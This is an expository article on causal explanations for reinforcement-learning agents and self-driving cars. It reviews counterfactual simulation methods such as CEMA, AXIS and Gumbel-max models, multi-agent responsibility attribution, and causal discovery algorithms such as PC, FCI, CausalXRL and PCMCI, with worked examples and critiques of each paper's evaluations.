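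CEMA's explanations agreed with experts' explanations in all four traffic scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tested. They then expanded the lane-change scenario to 20 vehicles, described by 180 features. CEMA still identified the same main causes, even though most of the features had no influence on the car. However, 100 simulated futures aren't enough to determine 180 weights uniquely, so its ranking of causes must depend partly on how the software chooses among equally good fits.

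CEMA also found the right causes from small samples, in tests with 5 to 100 simulated futures. To imitate worse predictions, the researchers raised α from 0 to about 32. At the highest setting, three possible paths with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 become almost equally likely, at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The weights barely changed. This is partly to be expected, since a logistic regression estimates how the odds of a lane change depend on vehicle 1's behaviour, and that relationship need not depend on how often the behaviour occurs. The test also covers only wrong probabilities, not what the simulator leaves out. If the simulator has no pedestrians, a pedestrian can't appear in an explanation, however many futures CEMA runs.

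### How causal is the ranking?

Gyevnar and colleagues write that CEMA finds causes by "correlating" features with the action across simulated worlds. These correlations are better evidence of causation than those in the delivery robot's log, because CEMA draws the other vehicles' paths at random, as in a randomised experiment. A hidden confounder is therefore unlikely to affect both vehicle 1's behaviour and the car's choice.

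But CEMA samples whole paths, so it does not vary a path's features independently. If vehicle 1 slows down only when it is about to turn right, "slows down" and "turns right" have the same value in every simulated future, and no regression can separate their effects. We would have to simulate a vehicle that slows down and then goes straight.

Some correlations may also arise because the action affects the feature. One feature records whether vehicle 1 is slower than the self-driving car, and CEMA measures it before and after the lane change begins. If the car changes lanes and speeds up, vehicle 1 becomes slower than the car because of the lane change. "Vehicle 1 will be slower than us" could therefore describe an effect of the lane change.

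The reward comparison has a different problem. Gyevnar and colleagues liken it to the average treatment effect in a randomised trial, but nobody assigns the lane changes at random. Suppose the car responds to vehicle 1 in each simulated future, with these results:

| Vehicle 1 | Car | Futures | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Changes lanes | 45 | 14 s |
| Slows down | Stays | 5 | 20 s |
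| Keeps its speed | Changes lanes | 5 | 11 s |
| Keeps its speed | Stays | 45 | 10 s |

The average time is 13.7 seconds with a lane change and 11 seconds without one, so changing lanes appears to add 2.7 seconds. If we forced the car to change lanes in all 100 futures, the average would be 12.5 seconds, and if we forced it to stay, the average would be 15 seconds, so changing lanes saves 2.5 seconds on average. Vehicle 1's behaviour is a confounder here, like the obstacle in the delivery robot's corridor. In the published example, CEMA rolls back only to the moment before the lane change, when vehicle 1 has already cut in. This limits how much the futures can differ, and CEMA's answer has the right sign.

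CEMA only samples futures and sorts them, although a simulator makes it easy to force an action. Even for a what-if question, it searches for a sampled future in which the other vehicle happened to behave as the user described. With enough recordings of real drives that began in the same situation, one could calculate similar scores without a simulator. In Pearl's terms, the calculation is at the level of association. This matters most if the forward model is a network trained on passive recordings, which Gyevnar and colleagues allow, because its predictions may reproduce any confounding in those recordings.

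The simulator is itself a causal model, since it contains rules for how each vehicle moves and how the car responds. With CEMA, engineers don't have to draw a graph, but they still have to get those rules right.

### A language model that questions the simulator

A later system, AXIS, does force changes. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give a language model a written description of the scene and the user's question, and let it send queries to a simulator:

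| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| ADD | Puts a new vehicle on the road with a chosen start and goal |
| REMOVE | Takes a vehicle out of the simulation |
| WHATIF | Makes a vehicle carry out chosen manoeuvres from a chosen time |
| WHAT | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a chosen time |

All of these except WHAT are interventions. After each query, the language model reads the result and drafts an explanation. After up to ten rounds, it writes a final explanation using all the results. In the lane-change scenario, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the car stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 didn't cut in and when vehicle 1 wasn't there. These are but-for tests on one vehicle at a time, so they would miss cases where two vehicles could each have made the car change lanes on its own.

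The researchers tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. In two of them another driver behaved irrationally, and in three some vehicles were hidden from view. Five language models explained the scenarios with and without the simulator. A different language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's. It also used the explanations to choose the car's goal and next action from four options. The table gives the scores without and with AXIS. (The paper's description of the experiment lists o1 instead of o4-mini.)

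| Language model | Correctness | Goal accuracy | Next-action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

Correctness improved for all five models and goal accuracy for four. Next-action accuracy improved for two and fell for three. GPT-4.1 had the smallest of the four gains in goal accuracy, which the paper describes as about 23%. That is a relative figure, and the score rose by 14 percentage points. Judging by the scores, there were about 22 questions, so this would be three more correct answers. With no explanation, Claude 3.5 scored 0.56 on goals and 0.53 on actions.

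The gains in correctness are probably overstated. The AXIS researchers reported the round whose explanation got the best combined ratings from Claude 3.5, while each model without the simulator had only one attempt. The best of several noisy ratings tends to be higher than a single one, even if the simulator adds nothing. The researchers also chose what information to give the models by testing correctness on three of the ten scenarios.

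It is also unclear whether Claude 3.5 rates explanations as people would. It often marked them down for leaving out exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues suspect people would find superfluous. Its satisfaction and trust ratings fell for three of the five models. The researchers plan to repeat the evaluation with people.

They attribute DeepSeek-V3's low correctness to its using REMOVE and WHATIF too little. But DeepSeek-V3 also had the lowest score without the simulator, and its score rose more than any other model's except o4-mini's. Newer language models may generate better queries, but they would still depend on the simulator for the answers.

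### Keeping the luck of the actual case

Both papers call their simulations counterfactual, but the simulations describe what tends to happen from a given situation, with new random factors each time. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense keeps the random factors of the actual case. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe how to calculate one. We first infer the exogenous variables from what happened, a step that a fresh simulation skips, then change the action and rerun the model with the inferred values.

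For the delivery robot's fast trip down the blocked corridor, a fresh simulation at the slow speed avoids high drain 40% of the time, but keeping the randomness from the actual trip avoids it only 25% of the time in the single-draw version. Similarly, if vehicle 1 actually turned right, a counterfactual about staying in lane should keep that turn, whereas a fresh simulation may send vehicle 1 straight on.

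Another meaning of "counterfactual" fits CEMA better. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises statements that keep the causal laws the same but let the background conditions change, preferably as little as possible. An example is "if the car hadn't changed lanes, vehicle 1 would have to have kept its speed". The paper cites experiments in which people switched between the two readings depending on the context. The backtracking reading is reasonable for finding out what the car was responding to, but we can't use it to find out whether the lane change saved time on this trip.

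### Four answers from the same probabilities

Even when an engineer replays a simulated episode with the same random numbers, the result may depend on how the programmer wrote the simulator. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

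The agent took its action and reached state 2. Suppose the simulator divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per state, draws a number, and picks the state whose interval contains it. If the program lists the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number under the alternative gives state 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number gives state 4. The order doesn't affect any of the probabilities in the table, so no experiment can reveal which program is right.

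State 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose state i occurred, and write p for the probabilities under the action taken and p′ for those under the alternative. Another state j can't replace i if

p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

The outcome changes only to a state whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original state's. In the example, the factors are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so only state 4 can replace state 2.

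Their Gumbel-max SCM meets this condition. It gives each state its own random number gⱼ and picks the state with the highest total:

next state = the j that maximises log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

and each uⱼ is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This reproduces the probabilities p exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, we draw many sets of these numbers, keep the sets that lead to the observed state, and replace p with p′. In the example, the probability that state 2 wins under both actions is

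1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/p₂, p′ⱼ/p′₂) = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) ≈ 0.19

Dividing by 0.25, the probability of state 2 under the action taken, gives 0.77.

| Model | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

All four models give the same value for every probability that an experiment could measure. Counterfactual stability is justified by intuition, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that it can't be tested with data. When there are only two outcomes, counterfactual stability allows only one answer, which is 25% for the delivery robot.

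A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers across all compatible models. This doesn't help in the four-state example, where the probability of each of states 2, 3 and 4 could be anything from 0 to 1. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) observes that the ranges are often this wide and that uncertainty builds up over several steps, so it adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) addresses another source of error, the transition probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. It bounds the Gumbel-max answers when each transition probability is known only within a range.

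Even wrong counterfactuals can help to find mistakes. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 hospital patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on their records after removing the data on blood glucose and diabetes. By standard estimates, the new policy was better than the original one, but it was actually worse. The Gumbel-max estimate was also too optimistic, but they could break it down by patient. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these records, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had predicted a quick recovery because it had no information about glucose.

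### Which actions should have been different?

A counterfactual model can also be used to look for a better sequence of actions. This explains a poor result instead of the agent's reasons. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the best sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. Write h(s, r, c) for the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still available. If a is the recorded action at that step, then

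h(s, r, c) = max { R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c), max over b ≠ a of [R(s, b) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)] }

The algorithm either keeps the recorded action or uses up one change. It works backwards from the last step, so it doesn't have to try every sequence. The probabilities P come from the Gumbel-max model and depend on what happened at the same step in the record.

The researchers applied this to the records of 73 people who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were eleven themes a therapist could choose for a session. With up to three changes, the expected improvement was small for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth. For one patient, it was 9.5%. The algorithm mostly changed sessions around the time this patient began to get worse, replacing work on thought patterns with work on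 daily activities. A clinical psychology researcher considered this sensible.

Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that the usefulness of these explanations depends crucially on the chosen causal model. Confounding is also a risk, because therapists chose the themes, probably in response to things about the patients that a severity score doesn't capture. The estimated effect of a theme may therefore be wrong, and the Gumbel-max model can't correct the error.

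### Sharing responsibility among several agents

When a team fails, people may want to know which member was responsible. This is difficult if the agents react to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have survived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine, even though the assassin would in that case have poisoned the water.

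Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore take into account what each agent knew. They start with a smallest set of actions whose change would have altered the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the counterfactual case, and part of the contingency otherwise. In the example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the smallest set doesn't include the bodyguard's action, and only the assassin's is a cause.

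Triantafyllou and colleagues also change how responsibility is calculated. In Chockler and Halpern's approach, an agent's degree of responsibility is m/k, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. If several causes qualify, the largest value counts. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink and would have tried again later if the first attempt hadn't taken place. Saving the victim requires changing both actions, so the assassin's responsibility is 1/2. Without the backup plan, it would be 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove an agent's own backup actions from k, so planning a second attempt doesn't reduce responsibility for the first.

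They tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, 19 combinations of causes and alternative actions would have let the team win. In games where the team took 12 actions, the 2015 definition wrongly included at least two actions in a cause in half of the cases. This counts as an error only if one accepts the new rule about information. When such errors were corrected, the largest combined change in the two players' degrees of responsibility ranged from 0.5 to 1.12, depending on the scoring method.

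These calculations assume that the analyst knows every random value in the game, including those behind the opponents' choices. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) drop this assumption. They use the Gumbel-max model to draw ten sets of random values that fit the record, calculate responsibility for each, and average the results. They also replace the exhaustive search for causes with a faster one. In a ten-card version of Euchre, the faster search found the exact answer within 420,000 steps when the random values were known, compared with up to 10 billion for an exhaustive search.

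When the luck was unknown, the method came within 0.25 of the right degree of responsibility for both players in more than 75% of runs. That is a large margin on a scale from 0 to 1. More computing power wouldn't remove the error, because the record of a game can fit many versions of the luck, and the players' responsibility depends on which version occurred.

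## How is a causal graph learned from an agent's experience?

CEMA and AXIS require a simulator, and the action influence model requires a hand-drawn graph. When neither is available, a program can try to infer the graph from recorded data, a process called causal discovery. Most methods look for independence between variables. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and conditionally independent if this holds among cases with the same value of a third variable.

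### Chains, forks and colliders

Larger causal graphs combine three small patterns, which Deng and colleagues call the chain, the fork and the collider. Each has two outer variables and one in the middle:

| Pattern | Example | Outer variables over all trips | Outer variables when the middle one is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Obstacle → slow driving → late arrival | Related | Independent |
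| Fork | Slow driving ← obstacle → horn | Related | Independent |
| Collider | Obstacle → late arrival ← broken lift | Independent | Related |

In the chain, the obstacle delays the robot only by slowing it down. Among trips at the same speed, those with an obstacle are therefore late no more often than those without. In the fork, the obstacle makes the robot both slow down and sound its horn, so the robot sounds its horn more often on slow trips. This association disappears if we compare only trips with an obstacle, or only trips without one.

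The collider is less intuitive. Suppose an obstacle blocks the corridor on half of the trips and, independently, the lift is out of order on half. The robot is late on 90% of the trips with at least one of these problems and on none of the others. The state of the lift doesn't help to predict the state of the corridor over all trips, but it does among late trips. If the robot was late and the lift was working, the corridor must have been blocked, but if the lift was broken, the chance of a blocked corridor is one half.

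Chains and forks produce the same pattern of independence in the data, while colliders produce the opposite pattern, so colliders are the main source of information about which way the arrows point.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

The best-known discovery method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate it on a four-variable graph. The collider above has the same shape if we add that late arrivals lead to complaints. PC receives only the records and works as follows:

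1. Connect every pair of variables with a plain line, which gives six lines.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Here, this removes the line between the obstacle and the lift.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that become independent when one neighbouring variable is known, then two, and so on. Once we know whether the robot was late, neither the obstacle nor the lift helps to predict a complaint, so two more lines go.
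4. Look for lines A–B–C where A and C have no line between them. If B wasn't among the variables that made A and C independent, B is a collider. The obstacle and the lift were independent without any help from lateness, so both arrows point to lateness.
5. Direct the remaining lines without creating new colliders or loops. An arrow from complaints to lateness would make lateness a collider between obstacles and complaints, so the arrow must run from lateness to complaints.

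PC has now recovered the whole graph. But if the records didn't include the lift, obstacles and complaints would be related overall and independent given lateness. That pattern fits a fork or a chain in either direction, so PC would leave both lines without arrowheads. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, and PC couldn't narrow it down with more data of the same kind.

PC does even worse on the delivery robot's log from the first example when obstacles are included. Any two of obstacles, speed and battery drain are dependent whether or not PC conditions on the third, so PC would return a triangle with no arrowheads.

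Other methods can sometimes find the direction of such a line from the noise in the data. They fit Y as a function of X plus noise, then fit X as a function of Y in the same way. In many cases, the noise is independent of the supposed cause only when the direction is correct. This doesn't work if the relationship is linear and the variables and noise are normally distributed. Glymour and colleagues add that it is difficult with discrete variables, especially those with few possible values.

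### Hidden causes and exact cancellations

PC is only reliable if the records include every common cause of two recorded variables. A related method, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), drops this requirement. Suppose a crowd, which nobody records, slows the robot down and makes the corridor noisy. The urgency of the parcel also affects speed, and building work also affects noise. The graph is

urgency → speed ← (crowd) → noise ← building work

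Speed and noise are related, but urgency is independent of noise, and building work is independent of speed. FCI therefore applies the collider rule and draws the line between speed and noise with an arrowhead at both ends. The two arrowheads mean that neither causes the other and that they share a hidden cause. FCI puts small circles at the outer ends of the graph because urgency, for example, may affect speed directly, share a hidden cause with it, or both.

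FCI can also rule out a hidden cause. In the example with the lift, lateness and complaints can't share a hidden cause, because obstacles and complaints would then still be related among late trips. But if the log contains only speed and battery drain, there is only one correlation and nothing to compare it with, so FCI would return a line with a circle at each end. This wouldn't help the operator, though it is better than a wrong arrow.

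Both methods also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from a coincidence in the numbers. The two coin flips whose product determines an outcome violate this assumption. Each coin on its own is independent of the outcome, so PC would remove both lines in step 2, and the resulting graph would wrongly show that neither coin has any effect.

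Researchers often defend faithfulness, the assumption that causally connected variables are statistically dependent, by arguing that causal effects are extremely unlikely to cancel exactly. This is reasonable if nobody chose the sizes of the effects, but engineers design controllers to cancel them. For example, a robot that raises its motor power on a slope to keep its speed constant makes slope and speed independent, although the slope does affect speed. Better controllers cancel such effects more completely, which makes the effects harder to discover from data.

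The causal relationships must also stay the same throughout the recording, which is doubtful for an agent that is still learning or a robot among people whose habits change. Finally, the tests can be wrong. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one mistaken test can affect PC's entire graph and that the order of the variables in the file can matter. The paper also describes a variant, PC-stable, that completes all tests of one size before removing any lines.

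### The clock and the agent's own actions

An agent's records are ordered in time, which tells us the direction of most causal arrows. If we allow arrows only from variables at one step to variables at the next, every arrow points forward in time and no loop can form. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) uses this restriction to avoid the constraint against loops that some discovery methods need.

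The agent's actions also help, because engineers can remove the confounding by recording everything the policy responded to. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026), which uses the example of a robot pushing blocks around a table, adds the further condition that the robot must have tried each push in each kind of situation. If a car always brakes for pedestrians, for example, its data won't include what happens when it doesn't brake.

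Records of human decisions are riskier because people often respond to things that nobody recorded, such as the severity of a patient's condition, which doctors sense in an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues. Even with an agent's own records, only the arrows from its actions are protected from this problem. If office doors open and the corridor then fills with people because a meeting has ended, a program without data on meetings may draw an arrow from the doors to the people.

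Random experiments on every variable would solve this problem. Madapathi simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables and, on half of the steps, set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. A neural network learned the graph and the equations together, with a penalty for each arrow it used. After 10,000 steps, it had found the exact graph in all 15 runs with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed 2 to 4 of the 56 to 66 arrows and added no false ones. A delivery robot can't set every variable, since it doesn't control how many people are in the corridor.

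Good results on a task are weak evidence that a learned graph is right. An earlier version of Madapathi's model seemed to reduce safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, although it had learned a graph with no arrows. The test only required the model to know that setting a variable to a value gives it that value, and Madapathi has withdrawn the claim.

### Learning a graph and training the agent in it

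In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn an action influence model from recorded steps instead of drawing it by hand. They divide each step into inputs (the current state and the action) and outputs (the next state and outcomes such as a crash). They test each input-output pair once and draw an arrow from the input to the output if the two are related when all other inputs are known. They prove that this finds the right graph if faithfulness holds and the outputs don't affect one another within a step.

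The test must account for the other inputs because the policy chooses actions based on the state. Otherwise, a state variable that affects only the choice of action would seem to cause everything the action changes.

A neural network then predicts each output from its causes. For output j, the weight of state variable i is

αᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ · qⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · qⱼ))

where the sum runs over the state variables that cause output j. The network learns a fixed vector kᵢ for each state variable and computes qⱼ from the action, so the weights depend on the action but not on the current state. The remaining weight goes to the action itself. For a given action, the program keeps only the arrows whose weights exceed a threshold. This produces a separate graph for each action, even if the actions are continuous, such as the throttle settings of a simulated lunar lander.

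To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps using the model and the policy, and traces the paths from the action to the reward. For a question with a foil, it replaces the first action with the foil and simulates again. In one StarCraft II task, the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The program's short answer to "why build supply depots?" is that doing so will raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps. Unlike Madumal and colleagues' graph, this one includes money, so it can also represent the cost of a building.

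Attention weights alone gave worse explanations. Without the independence tests, the network assigned game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots, because the agent always builds more depots as the game goes on. The tests removed the arrow from game time to depots. In a small artificial environment with a known graph, the full method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% for attention alone and 97.0% for a separate search for each action. A weight isn't an exact measure of influence, because the network multiplies it by a second learned quantity that may be large when the weight is small.

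The learned StarCraft II graph has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent didn't build enough extra workers to reveal the connection. In the lunar lander task, the program also found no causes for coming to rest. Yu and colleagues conclude that resting isn't important to the policy, but this doesn't follow, because the lander earns a reward for resting, and missing data would produce the same gap in the graph whether or not that reward had shaped the policy.

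Yu and colleagues also train agents inside the learned model. The agent collects real experience, the program updates the graph and the equations, and the policy then trains on simulated steps. Across four tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained with ordinary, densely connected models. Yu and colleagues argue that explanations from the model used in training are more faithful to the agent's intentions.

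This argument is partly convincing. The policy doesn't use the model when it acts, so the explanation may still be a rationalisation, but the model did shape the policy. If the model has no arrow from workers to money, the agent can't have learned from the simulated practice that workers raise its income. An explanation that leaves out this effect is then wrong about StarCraft II but right about that part of the training. The argument doesn't apply to their lunar lander explanations, for which they fitted a new model to a policy they had already trained.

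### Regression trees in CausalXRL

CausalXRL replaces the independence tests with regressions. Zhang and colleagues apply it to MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build units and fight. Experts choose the variables, which are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. The program then builds the graph as follows:

1. Replay many games and record the counts whenever they change.
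2. For each ordered pair of variables j and i, fit a model that predicts the next change in i from the current value of j. Include the other variables and the time elapsed in the game as further inputs.
3. For each recorded situation, compute the estimated effect of j on i:

   τ = f(j = 1, other inputs) − f(j = 0, other inputs)

4. Draw an arrow from j to i if the middle 95% of these estimates are all above zero or all below zero.

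The program standardises the counts, so 0 stands for the average and 1 for one standard deviation above it. The model f uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that sums many small regression trees and also provides a measure of uncertainty.

This procedure produces a global graph for all the recorded games. For a local graph, the program applies the same fitted models to a single situation and labels each arrow with the estimated effect. In one example, more Ranged units reduce the growth of Heavy units on the same side (−0.88), and more Heavy units reduce the growth of Ranged units (−0.55). These arrows can form a loop because each runs from a current count to a later change. Zhang and colleagues suggest following the arrows to answer what-if questions, such as how more barracks would affect the number of enemy Heavy units.

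The 95% rule is cautious, so a missing arrow doesn't mean that there is no effect. A unit that helps in some situations and hurts in others would fail the rule. In one global graph, raising the interval from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including three that match how the game works, where bases produce workers, workers build barracks and barracks produce Heavy units. Perhaps the counts varied too little, since a side that has one base all game can't show the effect of having more or fewer. At 99%, both arrows between Ranged and Heavy units disappeared as well.

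### When adjusting for everything goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues assume that the chosen variables include every relevant confounder. This assumption is doubtful in MicroRTS, because the counts leave out the units' positions and health. For example, an enemy force next to the base could affect both what a player builds and what it loses.

Their formula also leaves out the current value of the variable whose change it predicts. Suppose a player stops training workers once it has five and builds barracks at about that time. More barracks will then coincide with slower growth in workers, even if barracks have no effect on it. Including the game time only partly solves this problem.

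Holding more variables fixed can also create false arrows. Glymour and colleagues point out that the two causes in their collider example become related if we hold everything else fixed. PC avoids this error because it removes the line between two variables as soon as it finds any set of other variables that makes them independent. Yu and colleagues adjust only for earlier variables, as does CausalXRL, so neither ever holds an effect of the outcome fixed.

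That precaution isn't enough if there are hidden causes. Suppose the log records braking, lateness and later battery drain, but not obstacles or lift failures. Obstacles cause braking and lateness. Lift failures cause lateness and drain the battery while the robot waits. Braking and drain are independent over all trips, but among equally late trips, braking suggests that an obstacle caused the delay, which makes a lift failure less likely. Adjusting for lateness then makes braking appear to save power.

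### Half a second against twenty

Zhang and colleagues measured how long each method took to build a global graph, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Variables | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

FCI was faster than PC, which is odd because FCI starts with the same kind of pruning and then takes further steps. The two programs may have used different tests or settings. *Applying causal discovery to single-cell analyses using CausalCell* compares PC's running times with ten different tests. The choice of test affects the running time, so the 20.9 seconds describes one version of PC. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their own graphs predict the agents' actions, but they didn't check whether PC or FCI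 produced a more accurate graph.

The reported worst-case complexity is O(n²) for CausalXRL and O(nᵏ⁺²) for methods based on independence tests, where n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of neighbours any variable has in the true graph. The n² counts regressions, one for each ordered pair of variables, so 14 variables require 182. This count excludes the computation within each regression, which grows with the number of records, inputs and trees.

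By this count, Yu and colleagues' method also needs only about n² tests, although it relies on independence tests. They give its total computation as O(n³ N log N) for N records. PC can be slow because it searches for the right set of variables to hold fixed, and time order makes that search unnecessary. According to Glymour and colleagues, even PC can handle tens of thousands of variables if the graph is sparse and the tests are quick.

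### What the choice of variables settles

Someone has to choose the variables before any of these programs runs. StarCraft II provides hundreds, and Yu and colleagues reduced them to six. Zhang and colleagues describe a longer procedure, in which experts watch replays and propose variables independently, debate their disagreements, and vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. A variable must be observable, clearly defined, plausibly relevant and not redundant.

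Requiring variables to be plausibly relevant makes the graph readable, but it limits what anyone can discover. If the experts leave out a variable such as the dashboard light, it won't appear in the graph, however much data is collected.

Redundant variables cause a different problem. In Wang and colleagues' braking example, once we know either the distance travelled or the distance remaining, the other adds no information about what happens next. Yu and colleagues' rule tests each variable with all the others known, so it would find that neither distance has any effect.

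Camera images don't come with ready-made variables, so Kori and Russo build the causal graph from objects and their relations rather than pixels. In their tabletop example, a program must first identify the red block, the blue block and the gripper, along with relations such as one block leaning on the other. If the program doesn't represent the leaning, the graph can't explain why pushing the blue block made the red one fall.

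In Madapathi's experiments, a planner rejected actions that a learned causal model predicted would be unsafe. The planner did much worse when the model had to learn its own variables than when it used the observed ones. On the 10-variable systems, it scored 0.25 with observed variables and 0.68 with learned ones, where 0 is the result with the true equations and 1 is the result of ignoring the actions' effects. Every model without a causal graph did better than 0.68. Madapathi explains that an action on the third observed variable, for example, changed the third learned variable, although nothing in the training forced the two to correspond.

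## Why is causal structure hard to obtain for a robot among people and moving objects?

Researchers can replay thousands of matches of a game under rules that never change. But a delivery robot in a hospital may have only a few minutes of sensor readings about people whose intentions it can't measure and who may react differently tomorrow.

### Readings that barely change

A crowd that is dense now will probably still be dense in a second. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. Two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly will often rise together for a while by chance, and an ordinary statistical test makes them look related because it counts every reading as independent evidence.

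Suppose the crowd in the corridor has nothing to do with the temperature of the robot's motor, and each reading of either is 0.95 times the previous one plus random noise. For measuring the correlation between them, n pairs of readings are worth about

n (1 − 0.95²) / (1 + 0.95²)

independent pairs, so 1,000 readings are worth about 51. A test that assumes 1,000 independent readings, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, would then find a relationship about two-thirds of the time.

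Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, proposed a method for time series called PCMCI. It treats a variable at each moment as a separate node and allows arrows only from earlier moments to later ones. It has two stages:

1. For each variable, list every variable at every earlier step, up to a chosen limit, as a possible cause. Then remove candidates that become independent of it when others are known, as the PC algorithm does.
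2. Check each possible arrow with a momentary conditional independence (MCI) test. For an arrow from X to Y with a delay of τ, the test is whether

   X(t − τ) ⊥ Y(t) | causes of Y(t) other than X(t − τ), causes of X(t − τ)

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and everything after the bar is held fixed. Let X be the density of the crowd, Y the robot's speed and τ one second. The test holds fixed the robot's speed one second ago and the density two seconds ago, so it compares only the latest change in density with the latest change in speed. If the robot tends to slow down just after people arrive, the arrow stays. *Sensor data-driven analysis for identification of causal relationships*, a study of air pollution and asthma, attributes the method's much lower false-positive rates, compared with other common methods, to this extra conditioning.

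Like PC, PCMCI assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that causal relationships never change. *Towards Causally Interpretable Wi-Fi CSI-Based Human Activity Recognition with Discrete Latent Compression* (2026) lists a further assumption, that no cause takes effect within a single time step, which is doubtful for a robot among people.

### Reactions that fall between two readings

A person may step aside within half a second of noticing a robot. If the robot takes one reading per second, its approach and the person's step appear in the same row of the log, which doesn't record which came first.

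An extension called PCMCI+, from *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020), also looks for causal arrows within a time step. Autocorrelation helps it find their direction. Suppose the robot's speed and the person's position change together, and the robot's speed also depends on what it was a second earlier. If that earlier speed helps predict the person's position, the robot influences the person; otherwise, the person influences the robot. This is PC's collider rule, and it works only if the earlier speed affects the person solely through the current speed.

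The robot and the person often affect each other, as when the robot slows for the person while the person hesitates for the robot. A causal graph can represent this across time steps, with the robot affecting the person at one step and the person affecting the robot at the next. If both reactions fall within one step, they form a loop, which PCMCI+ doesn't allow.

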